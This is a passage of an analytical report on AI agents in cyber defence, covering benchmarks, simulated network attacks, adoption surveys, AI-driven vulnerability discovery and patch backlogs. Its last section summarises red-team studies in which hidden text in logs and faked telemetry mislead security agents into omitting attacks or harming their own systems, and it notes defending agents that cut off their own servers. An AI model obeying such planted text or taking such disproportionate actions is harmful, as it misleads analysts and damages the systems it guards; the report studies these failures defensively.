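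Benchmarks can also overstate agents' abilities or become outdated quickly. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises an earlier suite, CyberSOCEval, for reducing much of a SOC's work to multiple-choice questions, when the hard part is finding the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) and *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) both tested models of GPT-5's generation, so their scores probably understate what agents can do now.

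### The same models in attack and defence

In July 2026, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer tested the same models on both attack and defence in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026). The attack test has 39 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the model must break into a small system or crack a code to recover a hidden string. The defence test has 31 questions about two intrusions at a fictional company, which the model answers mainly by searching the company's logs. The last column of the table gives scores for a model given only the questions, with no logs or other tools.

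| Model | Attack puzzles solved | Points for investigation | Points from the questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88.4% | 14.6% |

The two tests differ in difficulty, so these scores cannot show whether a model is better at attack or defence. The lowest attack scores are mostly due to refusals. Fable 5 declined every puzzle, and Sol declined 106 of 117 attempts. After the testers' account passed the first level of OpenAI's verification scheme, Sol solved 87.2% of the puzzles. Its investigation score was lower in that run than in the earlier one, at 78.8%, and the cause is unknown.

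The last column shows that three of the five models earned about half the points without looking at any evidence, which is a reason to distrust the high defence scores. The dataset has been public since 2017, so the answers were probably in the models' training data. The test also helped the models on 23 of the 31 questions by supplying earlier findings from the same case.

Extra spending tended to help attackers more than defenders. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, solved 76% of the attack puzzles on a budget of $0.80 per attempt and 86% on $2.10. In investigations, doubling its budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score by less than one point. This fits the argument that attackers can easily check their results and keep trying. An investigator that has overlooked the crucial log entry gains little from more searches. But GPT-5.5 gained seven points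 from a larger budget in defence and only three in attack.

Price is unlikely to keep defenders from using such agents. Claude Opus 4.8 worked through all the questions three times for $28.80, or about 31 cents per question. These figures exclude the cost of the log system and of analysts checking the answers.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Because puzzles test skills one at a time and a real intrusion links dozens of steps, the AI Security Institute (AISI) also has models attack simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI reports that, at a fixed budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Increasing the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59%.

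The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success in April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 later finished it in one of ten. Because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it from people who have already downloaded it.

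AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

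The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching. On "The Last Ones", models were also not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. If even a mediocre team had a 5% chance of noticing each of 32 steps, only 19% of attacks would finish unnoticed. But the team might not stop an attack it noticed, and a five-hour attack can finish before the morning shift arrives.

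*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an even contest between attacking and defending agents. The experiments set an attacker running on Claude Opus 4.6 against defenders running on either the same model or a smaller one, alias2-mini. Several members of the team work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini. In the simpler experiments, the attacker had an hour to capture flags, files planted on the target machines. It captured almost the same number whichever model the defenders used.

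| Defence | Flags lost on a 6-machine network | Flags lost on a 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18–21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A single agent with control of every machine cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per session and lost no flags. On the larger network, however, the winning agents blocked incoming connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. The experiment measured captured flags but not lost service. A hospital defended this way would have kept the attacker out by making its own servers unreachable, which is the kind of damage Chismon warned about.

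Results were more mixed on two professional exercise networks. On one, the attacker took all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when an agent did, although existing protections were partly responsible. On the other, which modelled a company, the defending Opus agent cut the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace. The smaller model noticed the attacker ten times sooner on that network, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

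The defenders had administrator passwords and full documentation, and on the professional networks they could start work 30 minutes before the attack. Real organisations can also secure their networks long before an attack, but the head start means that much of the success came from closing security gaps in advance and relatively little from catching intruders during the attack. An organisation could get much of this benefit by having an agent propose changes for people to test and approve, without letting it act alone during an attack.

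In an earlier contest, cited by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Balassone and colleagues had agents attack and defend at the same time. They found no statistically significant difference between the agents' performance in the two roles, which suggests that attack and defence were roughly balanced.

### What security teams report

Many security teams are still deciding whether to use agents at all. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, reports an October survey by Flashpoint, a company that sells threat intelligence:

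- 25% of teams were actively using agents in cyber defence.
- 20% were running a closed pilot.
- 35% were considering adoption within the next 12 to 24 months.
- 20% had no plans to try them.

Palmer's article, which gives no sample size, reports that teams with agents used them to retrieve information and rank alerts, and in some cases to block addresses. Many were wary of giving an agent authority over actions that affect operations, and one respondent said a confidently wrong agent is worse than a slow one.

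A 2026 survey by Splunk, another security vendor, gives a much lower figure. According to Sophos, it found that 6% of chief information security officers had agents in active use and 39% were exploring them. Adoption may have grown between the two surveys, but they may also have covered different groups and used different definitions of an agent. Most organisations had probably not handed daily defence to agents by autumn 2026, so any effect on national breach totals would still be small.

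Surveys also suggest that few organisations feel able to control agents. *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (Montenegro, 2026) reports a survey of 933 cybersecurity decision-makers by Futurum, a research firm that advises many technology companies. In it, 55.9% had policies on AI use but no technical ability to spot or contain a hijacked agent that acts at machine speed. The total share without this ability may be higher, because the 55.9% excludes organisations that also lack a policy. In a survey by the identity-security vendor Saviynt and Cybersecurity Insiders, which Sophos also cites, 95% doubted that they could detect or contain misuse of AI tools.

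These survey answers are impressions, collected by firms that sell products or advice to worried customers. Respondents who have never faced a compromised agent can only guess how well their team would handle one. The answers still indicate how confident respondents are, and they make it hard to argue that organisations are ready to give agents wide permissions. A drill in which testers take over one of an organisation's agents would be better evidence than a survey.

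Incident responders may also be short of time. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, reports that Greg Davison spent a November weekend taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found that the incident-response firms he called were at capacity. We can't tell from one person's experience how widespread the shortage was, but such a shortage would raise the costs in the break-even example.

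Agents could ease such a shortage. If they halved the time a team needs for each investigation, the team could take on more cases, but not twice as many, because responders also have to rebuild systems, advise executives and wait for clients to make decisions.

### Faster work and fewer breaches

In both the trials and the surveys, agents are most useful for sorting and investigating alerts, and trust is the main difficulty. Security staff in Flashpoint's survey worry about agents that are confidently wrong. Bono's trial supports this worry, since analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict were much more likely to miss the attack. The sources differ more on how far the gains extend beyond investigation.

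Sophos describes cases in which an agent recommends containment within minutes, but the customer's procedures then require a change request, a maintenance window and up to 48 hours. If an agent cuts the investigation from three hours to one, as the prototype of Mohsin and colleagues did, and containment then takes the full 48 hours, the total falls by about 4%, from 51 hours to 49. If containment took one hour, the same agent would halve the total, from four hours to two. Much of the benefit therefore depends on decisions an organisation could make without buying an agent, such as agreeing in advance which accounts a night-shift analyst may lock.

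Vendors now promise to speed up the later steps too. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) presents a Microsoft system that turns one article about a threat into checks of a customer's exposure, new detection rules and a ranked list of fixes. This could save a team days of work, but the system's value depends on whether customers install the fixes before they are attacked.

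None of these trials, benchmarks and surveys counts breaches in real organisations, or compares the damage breaches do with and without agents. The closest measure they report is the number of machines lost in simulations. Real breaches are hard to study partly because serious ones are rare. Suppose 2% of organisations suffer one each year and an agent would cut that to 1.4%, the same 30% reduction as in the break-even example. A year-long randomised trial would need about 7,300 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No university could easily recruit that many, but Sophos has more than 625,000 customer organisations. It or another large vendor could run the trial by giving a new agent to randomly chosen customers a year before the rest.

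## Vulnerability research: flaws found, flaws fixed and flaws exploited

Vulnerability research ought to suit agents better than most defensive work because its results are easy to check. After a flaw is found, someone has to report it to the maintainers responsible for the program's code, who have to write and release a patch. Everyone who runs the program then has to install it. The repair backlog consists of discovered flaws that haven't been patched, or whose patches haven't been installed. AI has greatly sped up the search for flaws and helped with writing patches, but it has helped much less with installing them.

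### A contest with planted flaws

Researchers can tell how many flaws a system misses only if they know how many there are. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that made this possible, the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the language models could not remember them from training. Seven teams' systems then searched for about 143 hours with no human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit.

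According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). A year earlier, the semifinalists had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six of them in C programs. They supplied 11 patches for these flaws, all for Java programs.

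DARPA's headline figure of about $152 is the cost per task, not per flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission, such as an input that crashes a program or a correct verdict on someone else's report, and several teams could score on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total and found 72 different flaws, which comes to about $5,000 per flaw. That is still a reasonable price, since companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw.

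The contest was more forgiving than real maintainers are. A team whose submissions were wrong half the time lost only 6% of its score on a challenge. The organisers also supplied ready-made entry points for testing each program, and checked each patch against every crashing input that any team had found. Teams did not have to persuade organisations such as hospitals to install their patches.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws outside the contest, in more than 30 projects including Android and Linux. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take an interest. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission.

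### Project Glasswing and its backlog

The largest public record of AI-found flaws comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. It gives selected companies and open-source groups access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic initially considered too dangerous to release publicly, so that they can search their own software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of those findings, which stood as follows on 2 November:

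| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

AI models are finding suspected flaws faster than people can check and report them. Outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009, of which 1,862 had reached maintainers through this process. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 findings directly, without outside review. Some of the unreported findings duplicate known problems, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws it has lacked the capacity to report. A list of thousands of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be extremely useful to anyone who stole it, so everyone who runs the affected software now depends on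 Anthropic and its contractors to keep it secret.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, takes a much harsher view of the project. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts just 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 of them since September. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the ledger lists another 4,866 flaws as reported to maintainers but not fixed.

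Repairs lag far behind discoveries, as VulnCheck says, but its count overstates the lag. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the ledger with Anthropic's dashboard and finds that the 217 are part of the 629 flaws that maintainers have patched. The ledger seems to record fixes late. VulnCheck's own September analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), noted that the dashboard then showed 421 patched flaws. The dashboard figures therefore imply that maintainers patched 208 more flaws, rather than 15, in two months.

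Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own. The 1,654 duplicates in the ledger therefore show that Anthropic's process is untidy. VulnCheck also treats them as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but the definition doesn't support that reading.

Even on the more generous count, the backlog is growing. By 22 May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 of the flaws, according to dashboard figures quoted in Openwall (2026). The patched share has since doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports has nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At about 104 patches a month, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to clear those reports, even if no more arrived. This estimate is rough because some reports are wrong and maintainers will reasonably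 leave some minor flaws unpatched.

### What maintainers think of the reports

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours in May checking five flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had supposedly confirmed. Only one proved to be a security flaw, and it was of low severity. In November, he described a batch of 45 further reports from Anthropic. He had published 34 of them by then and assessed 25. Six of the 25 were security flaws, all of low severity, and the other 19 were not security flaws.

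Anthropic's statement that 94.2% of reviewed findings are genuine, which seems to conflict with this, covers only findings checked by outside firms. It also counts real bugs that were already known or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. VulnCheck links Stenberg's November batch to a newer Anthropic scanning service that leaves the checking to maintainers. Maintainers who receive unchecked reports should therefore not expect 94% of them to be right.

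The reports also exaggerate how serious the flaws are. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. This does practical harm because maintainers use the ratings to decide which reports to read first.

A large number of reports can be a burden even when every one is correct. A volunteer who spends two hours a month on a small program and receives 30 reports in one month would have four minutes for each and no time to write patches. Stenberg responded to the flood of reports by changing curl's rules. Since 26 October, anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity in curl has had to report it in public, where more people can help to assess and fix it. Over 90% of the reports curl had received in recent years fell below high severity, so the change should greatly reduce the work of handling private reports. Attackers will be able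 to read about minor flaws before a patch exists, but that risk seems acceptable if the severity ratings are right.

Other maintainers want as many reports as they can get. By October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to projects that had asked for everything in bulk. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cites Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as an example of how a team using AI can find and resolve hundreds of problems in one release. A hopeful explanation for the flood of reports is that AI is clearing out old flaws faster than programmers write new ones. In a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, rgmoore (*Significant raise of reports*, 2026) finds this plausible, provided that projects examine new code just as closely before they accept it.

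Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help a great deal in getting flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a small service that uses AI to search for flaws, verifies each finding and sends the maintainer evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. However, these figures come from the vendor itself and the scale is tiny. Anthropic has struggled to do this kind of checking at a larger scale.

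### Companies that can fix their own code

A company can fix a flaw in its own product without having to persuade a volunteer to do it. Glasswing's partners fix such flaws without listing them in Anthropic's ledger, so the public count leaves out what may be the project's largest benefit. In its first update on the project, Anthropic said one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. The Next Web reports that Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches. According to Techzine, customers using Claude Security, a related Anthropic product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November.

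*Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, an October 2026 article by Krebs on Security, reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year and credited language models for the volume. One update can contain hundreds of fixes, so the figure does not mean that customers had many times more work to do. But a larger update changes more code at once, so a cautious organisation may take longer to test it. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, warns that flaw counts reveal little about risk, since some flaws are far easier to exploit than others.

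Google and OpenAI run comparable programmes. Google had reported 20 flaws found by its Big Sleep agent by August 2025, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress from the head of an industry body that both companies belong to. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted security staff access to its more capable tools. Neither fact shows how many flaws the companies' users have fixed, so neither can be compared directly with Anthropic's 629.

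Some companies also repair open-source software they did not write. Red Hat's Lightwell project has fixed 400 open-source flaws, according to *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026). This help addresses the bottleneck more directly than another scanner would.

### More flaws on record

Publicly recorded flaws receive a CVE number, a shared identifier. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. A separate count gives 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's 2026 count is well above a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for the year, cited by Trend Micro (2026).

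Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise in reported flaws to AI, but this is more an expert's impression than a count. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified only 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, although many finders probably don't disclose which tools they used. Flaws credited to Anthropic make up about 0.5% of the year's total. Garrity (2026), in *The First CVE Wave*, found that Chrome's flaw count by mid-May was 563% higher than a year earlier, and that GitHub, a code-sharing site, had issued 476% more identifiers. APNIC also points to causes unrelated to AI, such as organisations clearing backlogs and the growing amount of software.

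### How many of them attackers exploit

Cornelißen reports that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. If that share holds while the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. At 1.4%, a rise from 48,150 recorded flaws one year to 100,222 the next would increase the number exploited from 674 to 1,403.

That inference depends on the share being the same in both years, but VulnCheck's report puts it at 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Direct counts of exploited flaws are a better guide, and all those below have risen by less than recorded flaws, which rose by 108%.

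| Measure of exploited flaws | 2025 | 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of the year | about 450 | 495 | about 10% |
| VulnCheck, exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 | about 200 | about 3% |
| CISA's list, 2026 figure to 27 November | 224 | 324 | 45% |
| VulnCheck, 2025 total against 2026 to mid-November | 884 | 1,363 | 54% |

The figure of 450 is an estimate, made by applying the 1.9% share to the number of flaws recorded in the first half of 2025, which was about two-thirds of the 2026 number. The 31-day figures come from The Next Web, and the count of additions to CISA's list comes from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

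Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) in August that exploitation was not growing from year to year. The first two rows broadly support this, while the other two suggest a real increase later in 2026. The figure of 1,363 needs caution. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues including VulnCheck's, shows 674 newly listed flaws in the first eight months, or about 84 a month. The monthly number would have had to more than triple from September to reach 1,363 by mid-November, so a difference in counting methods is more likely. The number of flaws that attackers exploit has probably risen by between a tenth and a half.

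Dividing exploited flaws by recorded flaws is misleading for other reasons. The two numbers often cover different flaws. Of the 884 exploited flaws that VulnCheck (2026) added to its catalogue in 2025, only 47.7% had identifiers from that year. Zero Day Clock does not calculate the ratio, partly because more organisations can now issue identifiers, which raises the number of recorded flaws without affecting attacks. AI searches may also find many minor flaws that attackers would have ignored. Trend Micro reports that the share rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. Attackers have also had little time to use flaws published in October, so the exploited share of 2026's flaws will rise.

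Attackers had exploited 14 of VulnCheck's 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%, which was close to the share for all flaws. They had exploited only two of the 442 credited to Anthropic, but that lower rate may not last because it is based on so few cases. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI had so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

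*Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. AI had increased the volume, but much of its output was fake, and the most common reason for rejecting an entry was that it contained no exploit code. These figures do not cover exploits that capable attackers write and keep private.

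### How long defenders have to install a patch

Estimates of the time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation range from one day to several months. VulnCheck (2026) found that the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Carrier Management (2026) quotes an adviser at Recorded Future, another security firm, as saying that the average fell from 72 hours to 24. These figures can't cover the same set of flaws. If half the flaws took at least 80 days, the average must be at least 40 days, even if attackers exploited the rest immediately. Recorded Future is presumably counting a narrower group of flaws that attackers exploited quickly.

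The fall to 80 days could have happened without attackers working faster. If the number of new flaws doubles, attackers have more recent ones to choose from, so the typical age of an exploited flaw falls. The share exploited on or before the day of publication actually fell, from 28.93% to 23.43%. No patching schedule can prevent these early attacks, because attackers are already using the flaws when most defenders hear about them.

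Patching becomes more urgent once a working exploit is published. Cornelißen cites CrowdStrike's observation that 88% of attacks for which exploit code was public began within 48 hours of the code's release. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* also shows that exploitation of newly published severe flaws rose from 71 cases in 2024 to 146 in 2025. That rise came before Mythos, so the newest models can't have caused it.

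Defenders are not keeping pace. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) summarises Verizon's annual study of data breaches, in which exploited flaws were the most common way in, at 31% of breaches. The median time to patch was longer than the previous year's 32 days. An organisation that takes a month to patch is ahead of the median exploit in VulnCheck's data but far behind an attacker who copies public code within two days.

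Installation is also one of the steps the National Academies' experts think AI can't easily shorten. The AI Cyber Challenge systems might help, because the contest required them to test repairs. DARPA says infrastructure operators are particularly interested in this ability, since many run customised equipment on which patches are hard to test.

Organisations can also cope by urgently patching only the most dangerous flaws. A CISA directive of June 2026 tells US federal agencies to set patching deadlines by four questions: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether an intruder has already got in. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) similarly argues for ranking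 flaws by exposure and actual exploitation instead of by severity score. A team that does this can leave most of the 100,000 flaws for routine updates.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, defenders had to get through all these stages within days. Security researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to audit PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws (*PHP rushes out emergency patches*, The Next Web, 2026). PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October.

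Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Accepting a limited loss of service to avoid a possible break-in may have been sensible for a news site, but it would be a much harder choice for a hospital.

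The feared wave of attacks had not come by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that attackers had by then broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Someone therefore had a working exploit within five days of the fixes, and any site that had not installed them was in danger. The first week went well, but attackers often exploit flaws months after publication.

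Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that advises on handling flaw reports, thinks the case was less novel than it seemed. In *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), she compares it with 2008, when many suppliers had to coordinate to fix a flaw that Dan Kaminsky had found in the internet's address system. She expects many more such cases because researchers using AI are auditing the same foundational code. When several groups can find the same flaw, each has less time to arrange a repair before someone else finds or leaks it.

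### How much of a head start restricted models give

Meserole argues that one of the best responses to AI-enabled attacks is to let defenders use advanced capabilities first. Glasswing is based on this idea, and Anthropic and, increasingly, governments decide who counts as a defender. The head start lasts only until attackers can find the same flaws with a model available to them.

Models that anyone could use were finding serious flaws well before Mythos. Meserole cites a system that found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in the summer of 2024, and a Berkeley team that found 15 previously unknown flaws in 2025 with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Trail of Bits, which came second in the AI Cyber Challenge, avoided the most expensive reasoning models, betting that cheaper ones would be enough if engineers divided the problem well. Speaking about the capabilities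 that caused alarm in April, Tyler Nighswander of Theori said "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". Theori sells a competing product, so it has a reason to play down Mythos, but the finalists' record in Linux and Android supports the claim.

The finalists released their systems as open source, so both attackers and defenders can use them. The systems need a language model, and in the contest they used commercial ones whose suppliers can block a user. Attackers can avoid being blocked by using open-weight models instead. These models have improved quickly. One of them, Kimi K3, later completed a simulated network attack that Mythos had been the first to finish.

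None of this proves that a smaller model would find the same flaws as Mythos. A fair test would give both models the same large body of code, with no hints, and count how many flaws both find. Showing a small model the faulty passage and asking what is wrong with it is a much easier test, because Mythos has already done the searching. The best field evidence of overlap is modest. Garrity identified 18 flaws listed in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people had evidently found at least some of those flaws without Anthropic's help, though not necessarily with AI.

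An open-weight model can help an attacker even if it finds only some of the flaws that Mythos finds. Suppose Mythos finds and reports 100 flaws in open-source programs, and an open-weight model can find 30 of them. If maintainers patch 12% in seven months, as they have with Anthropic's reports so far, and the patches fall evenly across the 100, about 26 of the 30 will still be open when an attacker starts looking. If they patch 80%, as in Cornelißen's much smaller project, only six will still be open. Keeping Mythos restricted for another few months would help defenders less than paying people to check and fix the flaws it has already found.

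## Red-team tests of defensive agents

An agent that guards a network spends much of its time reading text that intruders chose. In a red-team test, people with permission try to make a system fail so they can learn how it fails. Most published red-team tests of security agents use prompt injection. They show that hidden text can mislead these agents, but nearly all of them used small or old models. The best evidence on current models comes from tests outside security work, so judging today's SOC agents means combining both sets of tests.

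### Instructions hidden in log entries

*Poisoning the Watchtower*, by Rohan Pandey and Archit Bhujang, reports the most detailed SOC test. They assumed that the attacker has no password or access to the internal network and can only send traffic to internet-facing servers. The servers log the traffic, and a language model reads the logs. Pandey and Bhujang gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, three tasks: classifying each log entry as malicious or harmless, summarising it, and recommending a remedy.

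Pandey and Bhujang tried four kinds of hidden text: direct commands, false claims of authority, imitations of the system's own formatting, and text disguised as encoded data. They also tried four defence settings: no defence, labels marking the log fields as untrusted data, those labels plus a filter for suspicious phrases, and those labels plus a short list of permitted answers. In total they tested 48 combinations, each on 200 synthetic log entries. In each set, 120 entries recorded attacks and carried the hidden text.

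Direct commands never made the model classify an attack as harmless, and they corrupted at most 15% of summaries. The disguised text failed in every combination. False claims of authority and imitated formatting worked much better. This table gives the success rate of whichever kind of text worked best in each case:

| Task | No defence | Labels only | Labels and phrase filter | Labels and fixed answers |
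|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a remedy | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang emphasise the average attack success rate over all four kinds of text, which fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. The success rate of the most effective kind is more informative, because an attacker has no reason to keep using methods that fail. Even against the best defence for each task, the most effective kind succeeded in between 17% and 35% of attacks.

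Fixed answers seem to have made classification less safe than labels alone. Pandey and Bhujang argue that the model had already given weight to the false claim of authority by the time it chose an answer, so a shorter list of answers couldn't help. The rates have a margin of error of up to nine points, which could explain some of the smaller differences in the table but probably not this one.

The corrupted summaries are the most worrying result. With no defence, imitated formatting succeeded 96% of the time, yet the model never explicitly labelled the attack harmless in those summaries. Instead, it left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nothing needed doing. A SOC that checked the agent's output only for wrong labels would have missed these failures. An analyst might miss them too, since analysts in Bono's trial often accepted an agent's mistaken all-clear even with the original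 email in front of them.

These rates are probably too high for a SOC with a current model, because GPT-4o mini was small and already old. They may be too low for attackers who can adjust the text after seeing the result, which the test did not allow. Findings about prompt injection also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang's simulator, which was based on earlier research, predicted that direct commands would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but the real figure was zero.

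*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured how often injection attacks succeed against different models that write compliance documents. The attacks succeeded 55.8% of the time against GPT-4o (the larger version of GPT-4o mini), 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, and between 83.8% and 89.7% against three small open-weight models. If SOC work follows the same pattern, a newer model would prevent most of the failures that Pandey and Bhujang found. Repeating their experiment would take only 9,600 short queries per model, so a vendor could easily test its own product and publish the results.

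### False telemetry

GPT-4o mini could only write text in that experiment, but agents in IT operations can also change the systems they manage. They diagnose faults from telemetry, the measurements and error messages that software produces as it runs. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked such agents in *When AIOps become "AI Oops"* (2026). According to the summary in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the researchers sent requests that planted misleading telemetry, and the agents responded by compromising their own systems.

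This kind of attack is a problem even for a model that never confuses data with instructions. An attacker who can fake the evidence of a fault may not need to give the agent instructions, because the agent will choose the harmful "repair" itself. False readings mislead people too, but an agent can act on them within seconds.

Pasquini and colleagues also found that cleaning the telemetry, taking account of its structure, blocked the attacks without hurting the agents' normal performance. This defence may be harder to apply in a SOC. Much telemetry has a predictable format, so software can remove or replace whatever doesn't belong, but an agent checking a phishing email has to read the attacker's free text as evidence.

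### Filtering what an agent reads

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) combines a text filter with limits on what the agent can do. Three of its four authors work for the security firm Clone Systems. The filter uses a language model to decide whether a log entry merely describes an attack or contains instructions from the attacker, and blocks entries that contain instructions before the agent reads them.

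Koutidis and colleagues tested the filter on 200 hostile entries and 1,000 ordinary log lines. Without the filter, the model recognised 25.0% of the hostile entries and raised no false alarms. With it, the system caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked one ordinary line, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. One error is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. A team receiving 4,484 alerts a day could therefore have up to 25 of them wrongly blocked.

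The detection rate is less impressive than it looks. Koutidis and colleagues made the hostile entries by embedding prompts from three public collections in imitation log entries. Those prompts were meant to test whether chatbots will produce harmful content, and a request for such content stands out in a server log. A false claim of authority, which misled GPT-4o mini most often in classification, looks much more like ordinary SOC text. The test therefore shows that the filter can spot text that doesn't belong in a log, but is weaker evidence that it can spot text written to fit in.

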